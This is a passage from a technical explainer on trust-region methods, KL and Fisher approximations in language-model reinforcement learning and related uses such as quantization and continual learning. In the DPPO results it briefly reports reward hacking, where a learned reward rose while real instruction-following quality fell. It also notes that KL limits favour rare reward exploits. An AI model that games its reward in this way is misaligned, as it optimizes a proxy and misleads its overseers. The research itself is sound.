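where u_t is the ratio for token t. For a response of two tokens, the exact weight changes by u₁u₂ − 1, and the estimate leaves out (u₁ − 1)(u₂ − 1). It is exact for a single token and accurate to first order for longer responses.

The average of |u_t − 1| under the old policy is twice the total variation, so the omitted products are roughly as large as its square. Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, prove that

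true gain ≥ estimated gain − 2 · r · T(T − 1) · TV²

Here r is the largest possible reward, T is the largest number of tokens, and TV is the largest total variation between the old and new next-token distributions after any possible text. If the right-hand side is positive, the update is guaranteed to help. By Pinsker's inequality, a limit on KL also limits the error.

The bound depends on how much probability moves, not on the ratios. A token that rises from one in a million to 0.01 adds no more to it than one that rises from 0.50 to 0.51. The bound is also very loose for long responses. In *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) calculate that with 4,096 tokens, a KL of at most 0.0001 per token and a maximum reward of 1, it allows an error as large as 1,677. The bound justifies keeping updates small, but developers choose the actual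 limit by experiment.

### TRPO and its line search

Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), published in 2015, turns this idea into an algorithm. It maximizes the estimated gain while keeping KL(old‖new), averaged over the sampled states, below a limit. To solve the problem, TRPO replaces the estimated gain with its linear approximation and the divergence with the Fisher quadratic:

maximize gᵀΔ subject to ½ ΔᵀFΔ ≤ limit

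where g is the gradient of the estimated gain and Δ is the change in the parameters. This problem has a closed-form solution. The best Δ points along the gradient multiplied by the inverse of the Fisher matrix, and its length makes the quadratic exactly equal to the limit.

TRPO treats the step it computes from the quadratic approximation only as a proposal. In a line search, it computes the actual KL divergence and the estimated gain at that step. If the divergence exceeds the limit or the gain is not positive, it shortens the step and tries again.

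The line search is essential when the update favours a rare token. Suppose there is one state, the KL limit is 0.01 nats, and the only token to encourage has probability one in a million. The Fisher information of its logit is about one millionth, so the quadratic approximation reaches the limit at a step of √(2 × 0.01 / 0.000001), or about 141. If each failed check halves the step, the search proceeds as follows:

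| Logit step | New probability | Quadratic | Exact KL(old‖new) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 141.4 | almost exactly 1 | 0.01 | 127.6 |
| 70.7 | almost exactly 1 | 0.0025 | 56.9 |
| 35.4 | almost exactly 1 | 0.00063 | 21.5 |
| 17.7 | 0.98 | 0.00016 | 3.9 |
| 8.8 | 0.0069 | 0.00004 | 0.0069 |

The proposed step would make the token practically certain and leave all the others with a combined probability of about 10⁻⁵⁵. Its true divergence is more than 12,000 times the limit, because a quadratic approximation in the logits understates the divergence when a rare token's logit rises a lot. After four halvings, the step is acceptable and close to 9.2, the longest step the exact limit allows, but it still makes the token almost 7,000 times as likely.

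A line search that only shortens steps can't correct the opposite error, where the quadratic approximation overestimates the KL divergence. If the update instead lowers the probability of a token that starts at 0.01, the full step uses only 0.0066 of the 0.01 nats allowed. The search accepts this step, so the policy moves a little less than it could have, which is harmless.

Averaging over states is a more serious weakness. The improvement bound requires a limit on the largest divergence in any state, but TRPO limits the average instead to make the problem tractable. Suppose the rare token matters in only one of a thousand equally common states, and nothing changes in the others. The proposed step is then 4,472 logits. Eight halvings reduce it to 17.5, where the average divergence is 0.0037, within the limit. But in the affected state, the token's probability has risen from one in a million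 to 97%. Li and colleagues prove in their masking paper that no limit on the total divergence of a response, averaged over responses, can control the largest divergence at a single token. Their example is a policy that changes a lot in a context that almost never occurs.

### Closed-form steps without a check

Some methods take the closed-form step without a line search. The formula does not protect them from the 141-logit step, because its quadratic estimate of the KL divergence for that step is exactly at the limit. These methods rely on other features of the training for protection.

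The most common protection is probably that the policy has other things to learn. For a softmax whose logits can change freely, the closed-form step changes each logit in proportion to the token's advantage, which is the extra reward expected from choosing it over an average token. The quadratic is then proportional to the variance of the advantages under the old policy. In the one-state example, this variance is about one millionth because only the rare token differs from the rest. If the state also has two equally likely common tokens whose advantages differ by 0.1, the variance rises to 0.0025. The rare token's logit then rises by about 2.8 instead of 141, and the exact divergence stays close to 0.01 nats. A real network also shares its weights among many states, so raising one logit by 141 would usually alter other predictions, and the quadratic would include those changes.

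Developers can also use damping, which adds a small constant to the diagonal of the Fisher matrix. In the example, a constant of 0.001 caps the step at about 4.5 logits, and a constant of 0.1 caps it at about 0.45. This works, but the cap depends on the constant the developer picks and has no fixed relation to the true divergence.

When the logit changes are known, checking the self-concordance bound takes little compute. For the one-in-a-million token, the bound would rule out the 141-logit step and allow steps up to about 9.2. TROLL instead enforces the exact limit directly by projecting each token's distribution back into its trust region, which requires solving a small optimization problem for every token.

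### Ratio clipping in PPO

TRPO's use of curvature makes it expensive for large models. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), published in 2017, drops the quadratic and the line search, and limits the ratio of each sampled token instead. If A is the token's advantage, its contribution to the objective is

min(u · A, clip(u, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A)

where clip replaces u with the nearest value in the interval, and ε is typically 0.2. When a token has a positive advantage, its contribution stops growing once u exceeds 1.2. When it has a negative advantage, its contribution stops growing once u falls below 0.8. Either way, the gradient for that token becomes zero. Updates that bring the ratio back toward 1 still count in full.

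GRPO keeps this objective and estimates the advantage by comparing a response's reward with the average for other responses to the same prompt. This kind of clipping remains standard. *EPIC* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4 and GLM-5 were trained with GRPO, clipping each token's ratio separately, while Ling-2.6 and Qwen-AgentWorld were trained by clipping a single ratio for the whole response.

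Li and colleagues link PPO's interval to the quadratic approximation by showing that limiting (u − 1)²/2 to δ for each outcome gives an interval of 1 ± √(2δ). A limit of 0.02 nats therefore corresponds to ε = 0.2. The quadratic is accurate when every ratio stays near 1. If all ratios stayed between 0.8 and 1.2, KL(old‖new) could not exceed 0.0204, and the quadratic would be within about 14% of it.

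Clipping doesn't keep the ratios in that interval, though. It removes the reward for moving a sampled token's probability further, but that probability can still move when the network's shared weights change for other reasons. *EPIC* gives an example with two equally likely actions, one with advantage 1 and the other with advantage −1. Once the worse action's probability falls to 0.4, both actions' terms are clipped, and the objective is constant at all lower probabilities, so it neither encourages nor corrects further drift. At a probability of one in a million, KL(old‖new) is 6.2 nats, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

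When clipping does take effect, it limits rare tokens most. A token with probability 0.5 can gain 0.1 before it reaches the limit, while a one-in-a-million token can gain only 0.0000002. If every batch moved the rare token to the limit, its probability would take 51 batches to reach 0.01.

### DPPO: limiting the divergence instead of the ratio

Qi and colleagues argue that this restraint on rare tokens is a mistake for language models, whose vocabularies contain many thousands of them. The improvement bound requires limiting total variation, which is half the average of |u − 1| over all tokens. PPO in effect estimates that average from a single sampled token. Qi and colleagues illustrate the problem with a rare token whose probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01 and a common token whose probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80. The exact divergences and quadratic approximations below treat all other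 tokens as one outcome.

| | Rise from 0.0001 to 0.01 | Fall from 0.99 to 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio u | 100 | 0.81 |
| Total variation | 0.0099 | 0.19 |
| Exact KL(old‖new) | 0.0095 | 0.181 |
| Probability quadratic | 0.49 | 1.82 |
| Logit quadratic | 0.0011 | 0.051 |

PPO with ε = 0.2 blocks further increases in the rare token's probability but allows the common token's fall, which moves 19 times as much probability. The probability quadratic is about 52 times too large for the rise and 10 times too large for the fall. The common token lost only a fifth of its probability, but the error is still large because the other tokens were together a rare outcome, and their combined probability rose from 0.01 to 0.20. They supply 88% of the exact divergence and 99% of the quadratic.

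How PPO treats the fall therefore depends on which token is sampled. The common token is drawn 99% of the time and has |u − 1| = 0.19, while the other tokens are drawn 1% of the time and have |u − 1| of about 19. Each group contributes half of the average |u − 1|, so a single draw estimates that average poorly.

Qi and colleagues' Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization (DPPO) keeps PPO's one-sided rule but bases it on divergence. It ignores a token's gradient if the update would push that token's probability further from its old value and the divergence at that position already exceeds a limit. Computing the full divergence for every token would take too much memory, so the simplest version compares only two outcomes, the sampled token and everything else. The total variation is then the absolute change in the sampled token's probability. Another version tracks the 20 most likely tokens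 separately. In one run, these held 99.4% of the probability at the start and 99.9% after 100 training steps.

Merging tokens can only reduce the measured divergence, so both the two-outcome version and the version that tracks 20 tokens may miss changes. For example, if two unsampled tokens swap probabilities, the two-outcome version measures no change. In the experiments, it still performed about as well as the 20-token version.

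DPPO with KL uses the exact formula, so it doesn't depend on a quadratic approximation. Its limit of 0.05 allows the rise to 0.01 and blocks further movement after the fall to 0.80. For the total-variation version, the limit of 0.2 used in most of the large experiments would allow both changes. The limit of 0.15 used in the smaller experiments would block the fall.

These limits still let rare tokens become much more likely. Under the KL limit, a one-in-a-million token can reach a probability of almost 5% before DPPO blocks further increases, and under the total-variation limit of 0.2 it can reach 20%. As with the KL penalty, this helps rare exploits of the reward as much as rare correct answers.

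### What the DPPO experiments found

Qi and colleagues first tested stability on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, using 1,460 mathematics problems the model could already solve some of the time. A stable method should eventually solve all of them. Two methods without a trust region collapsed, even with a very small learning rate, while DPPO came close to a perfect score.

The choice of probabilities from which to measure divergence also mattered. Language-model training usually generates text with one program and computes gradients with another, and the two can give slightly different probabilities even with the same weights. Some systems measure each update from probabilities recomputed by the training program. DPPO's performance collapsed too when it did this instead of using the probabilities from the program that generated the text.

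Qi and colleagues next tested which updates cause collapse. Starting from an unstable method with no trust region, they blocked only updates on responses with below-average reward in which a sampled token's probability had already fallen by at least 0.5. These made up at most 0.5% of updates, but blocking them stabilized training. Raising the threshold to 0.8 left training unstable. This is fairly direct evidence that large drops in the probability of common tokens, which ratio clipping handles poorly, destabilize training.

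To test how clipping restrains rare tokens, Qi and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with GRPO and removed clipping for tokens whose probability under the old policy was below 0.1. Removing both the upper and lower limits worked best, and the model learned considerably faster. Removing only the upper limit gave little benefit. Removing only the lower limit sped up early training, but the outputs later lost their variety and performance dropped.

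The tokens that GRPO clipped most often included digits, mathematical symbols and words such as "Wait", "Since" and "Thus". They were improbable where the model sampled them, although they aren't rare in mathematical text. Many mark a change in the line of reasoning.

At larger scale, the comparison covered five configurations of Qwen3 models with 8 or 30 billion parameters, trained on about 13,000 mathematics problems. In all five, DPPO learned faster than GRPO and scored higher on AIME, an American mathematics competition. GRPO collapsed in one configuration, and CISPO, which caps the weights of large ratios but keeps every token's gradient, collapsed in another.

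DPPO also outperformed GRPO with a learned reward model. It raised a four-billion-parameter model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general instruction following, from 59.4% to 80.9%, compared with 77.1% for GRPO. These figures come from an early checkpoint. With further training, the learned reward kept rising while the AlpacaEval score fell, which Qi and colleagues attribute to reward hacking. A trust region limits each update, but many small updates can still move the model far from where it started.

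### Ratios that compound over a long response

DPPO evaluates each token separately, but tiny changes can compound over a whole response. If every token has a ratio of 1.0002, the product reaches 2 after about 3,500 tokens. In this example, the quadratic approximation is extremely accurate for each token but far less accurate for the whole response.

*EPIC*, published in October 2026, bases its trust region on products of per-token probability ratios. For each position in a response, it calculates u, the ratio of the new to the old probability of all the text up to that point. It then limits u − 1 − ln u, the term for this ratio in the exact KL(old‖new). The limit grows with the number of tokens and is looser for text that was less likely under the old policy.

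In an appendix, Li and colleagues measured how far the combined ratios move during training by recording the average size of ln u over all positions at each of 300 steps. The median of these averages was 0.697, which corresponds to text becoming about twice or half as likely, and all but two exceeded 0.5. Li and colleagues then compared the quadratic ½(ln u)² with the exact expression at three of the recorded sizes.

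| Recorded size of ln u | Error if the text became likelier | Error if it became less likely |
|---|---|---|
| 0.697 (median) | −21.8% | +24.5% |
| 0.926 (90th percentile) | −28.3% | +33.1% |
| 1.255 (maximum) | −37.1% | +45.8% |

The errors have these signs because the quadratic is in log-probability, which makes it too low when an outcome's probability rises and too high when it falls. PPO's interval corresponds to the quadratic (u − 1)²/2, whose errors have the opposite signs. For a change of median size, it is 63% too high for a rise and 35% too low for a fall.

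The choice can change the allowed range considerably. For a 1,000-token text whose old probabilities have a geometric mean of 0.7, the combined ratio can rise to about 5.6 under EPIC's limit. With the same limit, it could rise to 10.9 under the log-probability quadratic but only to 3.4 under PPO's quadratic.

Li and colleagues calculated their percentages by evaluating the error at an average value of ln u. They warn that this is not the average error over tokens, because the expressions are nonlinear. The two could be quite different if, for example, most positions had ratios near 1 and a few had very large ones. Still, the recorded values show that the combined ratios were not uniformly close to 1, so the quadratic cannot be assumed to be accurate everywhere.

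When used to train a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, EPIC averaged 39.3% on four sets of mathematics problems over three runs. GRPO averaged 28.7%, and the best alternative tested, DAPO, a variant of GRPO with a wider upper limit on the ratio, averaged 35.5%. Each score comes from the checkpoint that did best on the same problems, and the comparison didn't include DPPO. It also didn't include a version of EPIC that used a quadratic in place of the exact expression, so the gain may come more from using combined ratios, or from how EPIC adjusts its limits, than from avoiding the approximation.

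### When a large ratio is a warning sign

The case for tolerating large ratios on rare tokens assumes that they reflect learning. They can also be numerical errors. Li and colleagues, in *Trust Region Masking*, list several reasons why the program that generates text and the program that trains on it can disagree. They round numbers differently, and the text may come from slightly older weights. Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their subnetworks, are especially sensitive because a tiny rounding difference can select a different subnetwork. In the paper's example, a token has probability 0.9 in one program and 0.001 in the other. (It gives the ratio as about 900, but by its own definition the ratio is about 0.001, and 900 would require the reverse change.)

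PPO's clipping does not limit the gradient when a token's ratio is large and its advantage is negative. If the ratio is 900, for example, the minimum in PPO's formula is the unclipped term, and the token's gradient is 900 times larger than at a ratio of 1. This helps when training has mistakenly made a bad token more likely, because the gradient pushes its probability back down. But if the ratio is an artefact, noise causes a very large update.

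Large ratios also make estimates noisy, even when the ratios are real. *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (Yao, Zhou et al., 2026) shows that the variance of |u − 1| under the old policy equals the chi-square divergence minus four times the squared total variation. For the token that rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, |u − 1| has a mean of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.99, about 50 times as large. The probability quadratic, χ²/2, greatly overstates KL in this case, but it correctly measures how unreliable a ratio-weighted estimate has become.

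The masking paper discards an entire response if the exact KL(old‖new) at any token exceeds a limit. The reasoning is that one bad token makes all the later text unrepresentative of the new policy. The calculation adds little overhead if the system stores the full token probabilities from generation. In tests on an eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, PPO clipping made training less stable, while masking with a limit of 0.05 kept it stable. Neither a looser per-token limit of 0.1 nor a limit of 0.002 on the response's average divergence worked alone, but combining them did.

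The theoretical guarantee requires the divergence to stay below the limit in every context the old policy could reach, including contexts that never came up in the samples. If that condition holds, masking has nothing to remove. Li and colleagues acknowledge this. They use the share of accepted responses to test the condition and recommend keeping that share above 70%. Their new bounds reduce the possible error at 4,096 tokens from 1,677 to 8.2, or to 4.1 with additional limits on total variation. With a maximum reward of 1, even an error of 4.1 is too large for the guarantee to be of much practical use.

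Masking whole responses also discards long ones more often than short ones. If each token independently had a one in 10,000 chance of exceeding the limit, masking would discard about 5% of 500-token responses and 34% of 4,096-token responses.

### Disputes over uniform limits and hard cut-offs

In the later paper *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Mao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) question whether every token should have the same limit. They point out that a change at an early token affects all the text that follows, so its weight in the error bound is proportional to the number of tokens still to come. Their method, CPPO, gradually relaxes the limit on total variation over the course of a response, from 0.20 at the start to 0.25 at the end for their largest model. It also keeps a running average of the divergence and tightens the limit when that average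 gets too high.

They compared it with the earlier methods on three years of AIME problems. The scores are percentages of correct answers.

| Method | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-8B-Base | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 27.9 | 24.0 | 38.2 |
| DPPO | 28.2 | 28.9 | 49.2 |
| Trust Region Masking, largest divergence | 25.2 | 26.7 | 20.3 |
| Trust Region Masking, average divergence | 26.9 | 28.0 | 49.0 |
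| CPPO | 31.9 | 31.1 | 54.8 |

Masking by the largest divergence did worst on the biggest model. That model also produced the longest responses, so this is what one would expect if the masking discards too many responses. CPPO and DPPO measured divergence the same way and started from the same limit, so the difference between them comes from how CPPO distributes that limit over the response. When Mao and colleagues kept CPPO's set of limits but assigned them to positions at random, performance fell, which supports the argument about early tokens. The scores are each method's best result during training, so they are probably all somewhat too high.

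Yao and colleagues object instead to DPPO's hard cut-off, because a token past the limit has zero gradient and nothing pulls it back. An earlier method, Simple Policy Optimization (SPO), replaced PPO's clipping with a smooth penalty proportional to (u − 1)². Averaged over the old policy, this is a chi-square penalty with each token weighted by the size of its advantage, so it shares chi-square's problem with rare tokens. |u − 1| is 99 for the rise from 0.0001 to 0.01 but 0.19 for the fall from 0.99 to 0.80, so the rare token's gradient can overwhelm all the others. Such tokens come up regularly in training. Yao and colleagues found that 7.8% of the tokens sampled by a 30-billion-parameter model had a probability of 0.01 or less.

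Their alternative, DRPO, multiplies SPO's penalty by the token's old probability, so the average penalty is proportional to (Q − P)² instead of (Q − P)²/P, still weighted by advantage. Its effect on the gradient depends on the absolute change in probability, which is 0.0099 for the rise and 0.19 for the fall, and cannot exceed 1. The penalty is still quadratic, but it is not meant to approximate KL.

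DRPO matched or exceeded the best competing method across six training settings, while GRPO and SPO often collapsed when the software used low-precision numbers. Applying the penalty only beyond DPPO's limit worked about as well as applying it everywhere, which suggests that most of the benefit comes from pulling back tokens that have passed the limit. Training with no trust region also did well in three settings, but its performance dropped in the others.

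This is consistent with the case for chi-square penalties in χPO, which uses the penalty to avoid relying on a learned reward where it may be wrong. Yao and colleagues trained on mathematics problems and used rules to check the answers, so a rare token that earned a reward was much more likely to be useful than one rewarded by a learned model.

The evidence on hard cut-offs is mixed. Mao and colleagues tried a version of CPPO that reduces gradients gradually near the limit, and it did about as well as their hard cut-off. Unlike DRPO, however, this version does not reverse the gradients. The DPPO, CPPO and DRPO studies share an author, Xiangxin Zhou, and all rely mainly on Qwen models and mathematics problems.

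## Natural gradients and other uses of the Fisher matrix

TRPO's steps point along the natural gradient, which is the ordinary gradient g multiplied by the inverse of the Fisher matrix:

natural gradient = F⁻¹g

The ordinary gradient is the direction of fastest improvement when distance is the straight-line distance between two sets of parameters. Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019), in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, explain that the natural gradient instead measures distance by the KL divergence between the resulting distributions. *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* states this formally as a limit, in which the best parameter change that keeps KL(new‖old) below a small bound points along the natural gradient as the bound goes to zero. Training algorithms have to take finite steps, though, and the result of a finite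 step depends on the choice of coordinates, as it does with the ordinary gradient.

### A softmax step in three coordinate systems

Suppose a model chooses output j with probability p_j, and training aims to raise the average reward. Let A_j be the advantage of output j, its reward minus the average reward. The gradient with respect to the logit of output j is p_j·A_j, so an output with probability one in a million has a gradient only one millionth the size of its advantage, even if its reward is far higher than the others'.

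The Fisher matrix for the logits is diag(p) − ppᵀ. Multiplying it by the vector of advantages gives p_j·A_j − p_j·Σ p_k·A_k. The second term is zero because advantages average to zero, so the product is the gradient itself. The natural gradient is therefore just the vector of advantages, because the inverse Fisher matrix cancels the factor p_j. (Strictly, the matrix has no inverse, because adding a constant to every logit changes nothing. Raykov and Veiga (2026), in *Information-Geometric Forward Policy Training in GFlowNets*, use a pseudo-inverse, which leaves that direction out.)

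This makes a large difference for rare outputs. Suppose a one-in-a-million output has reward 1, all others have reward 0, and the parameter is the output's log-odds. To raise its probability to 1%, ordinary gradient ascent in very small steps needs step sizes that total about a million. Natural-gradient ascent needs step sizes that total 9.2.

A natural-gradient step of size η adds η·A_j to each logit, which multiplies each probability by exp(η·A_j) and renormalizes. The resulting model is exactly the best model under a KL penalty with β = 1/η. With η = 10, the rare output's probability reaches 2.2%, as it did with β = 0.1.

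The exact match is surprising because the step comes from a linear approximation of the reward and a quadratic approximation of KL, and both are very inaccurate here. The linear approximation predicts a reward gain of 0.00001, while the true gain is 0.022. The quadratic approximation gives a penalty of 0.000005, while the true penalty is 0.019. These errors cancel when solving for the best step because the exact solution also changes the logits in proportion to the advantages. The cancellation depends on fixing η in advance. TRPO instead sets the step length so that the quadratic approximation reaches the KL limit, which produced the proposal of 141 logits.

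With the probabilities as coordinates, the same natural gradient adds η·p_j·A_j to each probability p_j. The ratio of new to old probability is 1 + η·A_j, the same linear multiplier that the quadratic penalty gives. With the square roots of the probabilities as coordinates, the ratio is (1 + η·A_j/2)² before renormalizing. The table shows how many times as likely the one-in-a-million output becomes after one step.

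| Step size η | Probabilities | Square roots | Logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.11 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.25 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 11 | 36 | 22,000 |

A linear step can also leave the range of valid probabilities. If half of the outputs have reward 1 and half have reward 0, a step of 10 in probability coordinates gives the two halves probabilities of 3 and −2. The same step in logits gives 99.995% and 0.0045%.

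Smaller steps reduce the disagreement. If training takes a hundred steps of 0.1 and recalculates the Fisher matrix each time, the rare output becomes about 14,000 times as likely in probability coordinates and 22,000 times in logits. The paths coincide only in the limit of infinitely small steps, so the natural gradient is independent of coordinates only in that limit.

### Damping, clipping and line search

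A neural network's Fisher matrix usually has some very small eigenvalues, and inverting the matrix turns these into very large multipliers. Martens warns in *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* that the result is often "very large and very poor update proposals", because the quadratic model is inaccurate for steps that large.

A small eigenvalue can mean that a change in the weights has almost no effect on any output, or that it has a strong effect but only on rare outcomes. Raykov and Veiga's formula for GFlowNets illustrates the second case. These models build an object in steps and aim to produce each object with a probability proportional to its reward. If every state has its own logits, its part of the Fisher matrix is diag(p) − ppᵀ times the expected number of visits to that state, where p is the vector of action probabilities there. The logit of an action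 with probability 0.001, in a state that the model visits once in a thousand runs, therefore has a Fisher information of about one millionth.

Damping replaces F with F + λI, where I is the identity matrix and λ is a small positive constant. For a single log-odds, this multiplies the natural-gradient step by F/(F + λ). The table compares a common output, which starts at probability one half, with the one-in-a-million output. Both have reward 1, all alternatives have reward 0, and the step size is 10.

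| λ | Common output's step, in logits | Rare output's step, in logits | Rare output's new probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 2.2% |
| 0.000001 | 10 | 5 | 0.015% |
| 0.00001 | 10 | 0.91 | 0.00025% |
| 0.001 | 9.96 | 0.01 | 0.0001% |

Damping prevents the dangerous steps, but it also removes most of the natural gradient's correction for rarity. For outputs much rarer than λ, the damped step is close to the ordinary gradient's step divided by λ, so it is again proportional to the output's probability. *Accelerating Natural Gradient with Higher-Order Invariance* (2018) makes the general point that heavy damping "wipes out small eigenvalue directions" and turns the method into ordinary gradient descent, which depends on the coordinates at any step size. (TRPO rescales the damped step until it reaches the KL limit, so the same λ of 0.001 allowed the rare token to move by 4.5 logits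 in the earlier example.)

The experiments in *Accelerating Natural Gradient with Higher-Order Invariance* use a different kind of damping, which adds a multiple of the Fisher matrix's diagonal. For a single log-odds, this shrinks the step by the same factor however rare the output is. Rare outputs therefore keep their relative speed, but the damping doesn't limit the size of their steps. In a related approach, *VERPO* adds a small positive constant to the Fisher penalty of each proposed correction and weighs the sum against the correction's benefit. When a correction affects only rare tokens, the Fisher penalty is close to zero, so the constant mostly determines how much of the correction the method accepts.

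Martens argues that no fixed λ can be right throughout training, because the range over which the quadratic is accurate changes. *Revisiting Natural Gradient for Deep Networks* (2013) describes a common rule that raises the damping when the local model predicts the change in training error badly and lowers it when the prediction is good. This rule is a weak check on rare outcomes because they contribute so little to the average error. An output whose probability rises from one in a million to one in a thousand changes the average reward by only about 0.001, even if its reward is 1.

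Clipping limits the length of the whole step, so its effect depends on how one measures length. Limiting the Fisher quadratic in logits would allow the 141-logit step. Limiting the difference between the largest and smallest logit changes works much better, because it also limits the quadratic's relative error.

Clipping shrinks useful changes along with dangerous ones. If a rare output's logit would rise by 10 and a common output's by 1, a limit of 1 reduces the common output's change to about 0.1. Martens makes the same objection to choosing a smaller step size. In his earlier experiments with neural networks, damped updates at full length made much more progress than undamped updates at the best possible length.

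TRPO's line search also scales every direction equally, but it doesn't use the quadratic approximation to decide whether to accept a step. *Optimizing Neural Networks with Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature* (2015), which introduced a widely used approximation of the Fisher matrix, reports that adaptive damping, line searches and trust regions all tend to work much better than a learning rate alone or fixed damping.

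### Estimating the Fisher matrix from samples and labels

The Fisher matrix averages over everything the model might output, so for large models it has to be estimated from samples. When the samples miss a rare outcome, inverting the estimate can give a step that is far too large. In the earlier example, 10,000 samples missed a 1-in-100,000 outcome, and its estimated Fisher information was 100,000 times too small. With an exact gradient and a step size of 10, the natural-gradient step should be 10 logits, but this estimate makes it a million. If the outcome appears once in the samples, the step is 1 logit. If the gradient is estimated from the same samples and only the missing outcome is rewarded, the step is zero.

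Damping makes the result less sensitive to such errors. Raykov and Veiga prove that if the error in the Fisher matrix is at most a fraction ρ of F + λI, and the gradient is exact, the damped step has a relative error of at most ρ/(1−ρ). For the missing outcome and a λ of 0.001, ρ is about 1%. But this bound applies only to the damped step, which in this case is 1% of the size of the undamped one.

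Many methods instead use an "empirical Fisher" matrix, which averages the squared gradients of the log-probabilities of the training labels rather than of outputs drawn from the model. Kunstner and colleagues point out that this matrix is not a sample estimate of the Fisher matrix, because the labels don't come from the model's distribution. The two matrices agree if the model matches the true distribution and there is enough data for the model's size.

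Suppose an outcome has probability p under the model and frequency q among the labels. The Fisher information of its log-odds is p(1−p), while the empirical version is q(1−p)² + (1−q)p². The table compares the steps these two values give when the model is trained to match the labels, using a step size of 1.

| | Model 0.000001, labels 0.01 | Model 0.01, labels 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|
| Change needed, in logits | +9.2 | −9.2 |
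| Fisher information | 0.000001 | 0.0099 |
| Empirical Fisher | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Natural-gradient step | +9,999 | −1.0 |
| Step with the empirical Fisher | +1.0 | −99 |

The empirical Fisher is 10,000 times too large when the model underestimates a rare outcome and about 100 times too small when the model overestimates it. Neither the exact nor the empirical Fisher gives a reliable finite step. In the first column, the step from the exact Fisher overshoots wildly, while the empirical Fisher happens to give a moderate step in the right direction.

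The second column shows the usual situation late in training, when a model is confident and correct. If it gives the correct label a probability of 99%, the empirical Fisher is about 1% of the true value, and it goes to zero as the fit becomes perfect. Martens gives a simpler example with a squared error of ½θ², where the Fisher information is 1 but the empirical version is θ². The step is then proportional to 1/θ and grows as θ approaches the solution, so the method never converges with a fixed step size.

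Kunstner and colleagues compared the Fisher and the empirical Fisher on small regression and classification problems. On one classification dataset, the empirical Fisher worked well. On another, its steps had the right direction but poor lengths. On a dataset of Boston house prices, the two methods' steps at times pointed in almost opposite directions. Martens shows that the empirical Fisher is also independent of coordinates for infinitely small steps, so this property doesn't prevent these problems.

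Methods based on the empirical Fisher often work in practice, and Kunstner and colleagues suggest that it may help by adapting to gradient noise rather than to curvature. To estimate curvature, they recommend sampling one label from the model for each input, which takes no more computation than the empirical Fisher and gives the true Fisher matrix on average. This average accuracy helps little with a rare outcome, because most samples don't include it.

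### Weight quantization

Natural-gradient methods can recalculate the Fisher matrix after every step. Other methods use it once, to predict the effect of a single large change such as quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits. In *Optimal Formats for Weight Quantisation*, Orr, Ribar and Luschi (2025) aim to round the weights while keeping KL(old‖new) low. They replace the divergence with the Fisher quadratic, drop every term that involves two different weights, and treat the Fisher information as constant within each tensor (a block of weights). This leaves the squared rounding error of each tensor, multiplied by its average Fisher information.

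This gives a simple rule for dividing up memory, in which a tensor with four times the Fisher information gets one extra bit per weight. Orr and colleagues see no particular reason for the dropped terms to be small, and they write that the assumption of a small change is "harder to justify at very low bit widths".

They checked the prediction against measured KL, estimated from the most likely tokens, by adding random noise to one tensor at a time at several noise levels. For most models the prediction followed the measurements, but for Google's Gemma 3 models it overestimated the effect of noise in some early layers. The allocation rule improved results for 8 of 11 models, saving up to 0.25 bits per weight, and the exceptions included two Gemma models.

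Rounding a whole model to three bits is a much harsher test than adding noise to a single tensor. Orr and colleagues rounded an eight-billion-parameter Llama model to three bits without further training and measured a KL between 0.205 and 9.115 nats, depending on the format. Accuracy on easy science questions fell from 90.0% to 84.4% for the format with the lowest KL, and to 27.2%, close to guessing, for the format with the highest. A KL of 9.115 nats means that the tokens the original model would produce became about 9,000 times less likely on a geometric average, so the small-change assumption clearly fails for that format.

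The allocation rule works even when the quadratic approximation is fairly inaccurate. If the estimate is wrong by the same factor for every tensor, the allocation doesn't change. If the estimate for one tensor is off by a factor of two, that tensor's allocation shifts by only about half a bit. Orr and colleagues also rank the formats by measured KL, so their comparison doesn't depend on the approximation.

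### Continual learning

A network that learns one task after another tends to forget the earlier ones. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) discourages this by penalizing changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks. *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning* (Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues, 2018) derives this penalty as the quadratic approximation of KL(old‖new), using only the diagonal of the empirical Fisher matrix.

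"Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning" points out a problem with calculating the Fisher matrix at the end of a task. The gradients are then close to zero, so the penalty for changing weights is negligible and the network forgets. The paper's EWC++ partly solves this by keeping a moving average of the matrix during training. The full method also scores each weight by how much it contributed to learning throughout training.

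Even the true Fisher information would give too weak a penalty against severe forgetting. Suppose a binary classifier gives the correct label a probability of 99.9%, and learning a new task reduces this to 0.1%. The log-odds fall by 13.8, and KL(old‖new) is 6.9 nats. The quadratic approximation with the true Fisher information gives 0.095 nats, which is 72 times too small. With the empirical Fisher computed at the end of the first task, it gives 0.000095 nats, which is 72,000 times too small. The wrong label was a rare outcome that became common, so the error has the same cause as in the one-in-a-million example.

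Chaudhry and colleagues evaluate the methods on two image datasets, measuring accuracy, the drop from each task's best earlier accuracy, and the ability to learn new tasks. These results show whether a penalty is useful in practice, but not how closely it matches the exact KL. Tuning the penalty coefficient for accuracy can compensate for a quadratic that is too small overall, but not for errors that differ from one input to another.

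### Robustness to changed inputs

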